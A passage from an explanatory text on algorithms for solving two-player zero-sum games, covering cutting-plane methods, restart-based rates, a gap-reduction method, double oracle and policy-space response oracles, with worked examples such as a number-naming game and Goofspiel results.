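| Ellipsoid method, 1979 | n² log κ | n⁴ log κ |
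| Volumetric centre (Vaidya), 1989 | n log κ | n^(1+ω) log κ |
| Centre of gravity by random walks, 2004 | n log κ | n⁷ log κ |
| Lee and colleagues, 2015 | n log κ | n³ log³ κ |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2020 | n log κ | n³ log κ |

Here ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. Maier (November 2026) reports in "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2" that OpenAI claims ω is exactly 9/4. If that is correct, Vaidya's arithmetic grows as n^3.25.

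Pravin Vaidya's method keeps a selection of past cuts and tests a point, the volumetric centre, that balances its distances from all of them. It chooses the cuts and finds the centre using leverage scores, which measure how much each cut matters. Recomputing these scores takes most of the time. Lee, Sidford and Wong (2015), in *A Faster Cutting Plane Method and its Implications*, use random sampling to estimate the changes in the scores with little computation. Jiang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *An Improved Cutting Plane Method for Convex Optimization, Convex-Concave Games*, run Vaidya's method in phases and remove the accumulated errors between phases. This saves a factor of log² κ, which matters for exact solutions. In the box game with ten boxes, an exact solution requires an error of about 10⁻⁵⁸, and log² κ is about 18,000.

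Nemirovski and David Yudin proved that any method needs at least order n log κ calls. Jiang and colleagues expect that the n² operations per call are also necessary.

The newer methods use the same kind of oracle as the ellipsoid method, so they also work when both players have exponentially many strategies. The reduction in steps is then larger, because it applies to both levels of the nested search. For 1,000 variables and ε = 0.01, the centre-of-gravity bound is about 36,000 steps per run, compared with 33 million for the ellipsoid method. Two nested runs make about 1.3 billion best-response calls instead of 10¹⁵. With n² further operations per call, that is about 15 days of arithmetic instead of 35,000 years. Hidden constants in the newer methods may make the 15 days considerably longer.

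Jiang and colleagues show how to avoid nesting in some cases by searching for both players' strategies, x and y, in a single run of dimension n + m. The payoffs enter only through My and Mᵀx, but the run must also test whether x and y lie in their polytopes. The matching duel has a fast separation routine for this test, so one run is enough for that game.

### Rates that depend on the game

A method with the 1/ε rate reaches a log(1/ε) rate if it restarts often enough. Suppose the gap of every pair of strategies is at least δ times the pair's distance from the set of equilibria. A pair with gap g is then at most g/δ from that set. Starting from this pair, an accelerated method needs about ‖A‖ × (g/δ)/(g/2) = 2‖A‖/δ steps to halve the gap, where ‖A‖ measures the size of the payoff matrix. This number does not depend on g, so it is the same for every halving. Andrew Gilpin, Javier Peña and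 Tuomas Sandholm used this idea to reach a gap of ε in about (‖A‖/δ) ln(1/ε) steps.

The constant δ can be tiny, even in a simple game. Suppose player 1 has two strategies that earn 0.5 and 0.499, and player 2 has only one strategy. Playing the worse strategy creates a gap of 0.001 at a distance of √2 from the equilibrium, so ‖A‖/δ is about 1,000. The restarts work just as well on strategy polytopes that are easy to project onto, because the gap there is also a piecewise linear function. But nobody knows δ before solving the game, and it may be exponentially small.

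Fasoulakis and colleagues lower the gap directly. With payoffs between 0 and 1, one step of their method goes roughly as follows:

1. For each player, list the replies whose payoffs are within ρ of the best reply to the opponent's current strategy.
2. Solve a linear program for the pair of strategies with the smallest gap when only the listed replies count.
3. Move part of the way from the current pair towards that pair.

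If the move covers a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the distance, no unlisted reply can become the best one. The pair from step 2 has a gap of at most zero against the listed replies, since an equilibrium would achieve that. Each step therefore multiplies the gap by at most 1/(1 + ρ), and reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of (1/ρ) log(1/ε) steps. With ρ = 0.1, each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes about 24 linear programs.

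The user chooses ρ, and the game determines how long the lists are. In experiments with up to thousands of strategies per player, the lists were short on average, and the method was about as fast as optimistic gradient descent and often faster. The method does not work when there are too many pure strategies to write out, because the linear program has a variable for each one.

### Solving a small game that grows

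Double oracle, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003, needs only best responses and the payoffs of single pairs of pure strategies:

1. Start with one or a few pure strategies for each player.
2. Solve the game restricted to these strategies exactly with a linear program.
3. Find each player's best response in the full game to the other's strategy from step 2.
4. If neither response improves on the restricted game's value, stop. Otherwise add the responses and go back to step 2.

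When the method stops, the restricted solution is an exact equilibrium of the full game. In every round, the two responses also give the usual bound on how far the current strategies are from equilibrium. The method works when both players have exponentially many strategies. It needs no bilinear form, projections or noise, and its oracles receive only short lists of strategies with their probabilities.

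The number of rounds, however, can be as large as the number of pure strategies. Suppose each player names a number from 1 to N. A tie counts as half a win. A player whose number is exactly one higher than the opponent's wins for certain, and one who is further ahead wins with probability ¾. Both players should name N, and the value is ½. If both start with 1, the best reply is 2. In the game restricted to 1 and 2, both players name 2, and the best reply to that is 3. The method adds one number per round until it reaches N. After 1,000 rounds, even the best mixture of the numbers found so far wins with probability at most ¼ against the next number.

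Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that this problem is general. Policy-space response oracles are versions of double oracle that learn best responses by reinforcement learning, and many replace the equilibrium in step 2 with another mixture. For every rule that picks the mixture from the restricted payoff table alone, there is a game with N strategies in which the method either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all N.

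Their own variant first collects several candidates by computing best responses to the restricted equilibrium and to random mixtures of the current strategies. For each candidate, it estimates how well the set enlarged by that candidate could do against every opponent in the full game. It then adds the best candidate and the strongest reply to the enlarged set's best mixture. With many candidates, the expected number of additions on the family of bad games from their proof is at most about 2 + 2S, where S is the number of pure strategies in an equilibrium.

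They tested the variant on games including Goofspiel, in which two players bid the cards in their hands for a series of prizes. In the 13-card game, after 154 million simulated moves, a perfect opponent could gain an estimated 0.046 against the best mixture of the strategies found. The figure was 0.193 for the ordinary version with restricted equilibria and 0.132 for the best competing method. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, the ordinary version was slightly better.

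The new variant also does badly on the number game. The best reply to any mixture of the numbers 1 to k is never higher than k + 1, so a method that adds only best replies to mixtures of its current strategies has to climb to N one number at a time.
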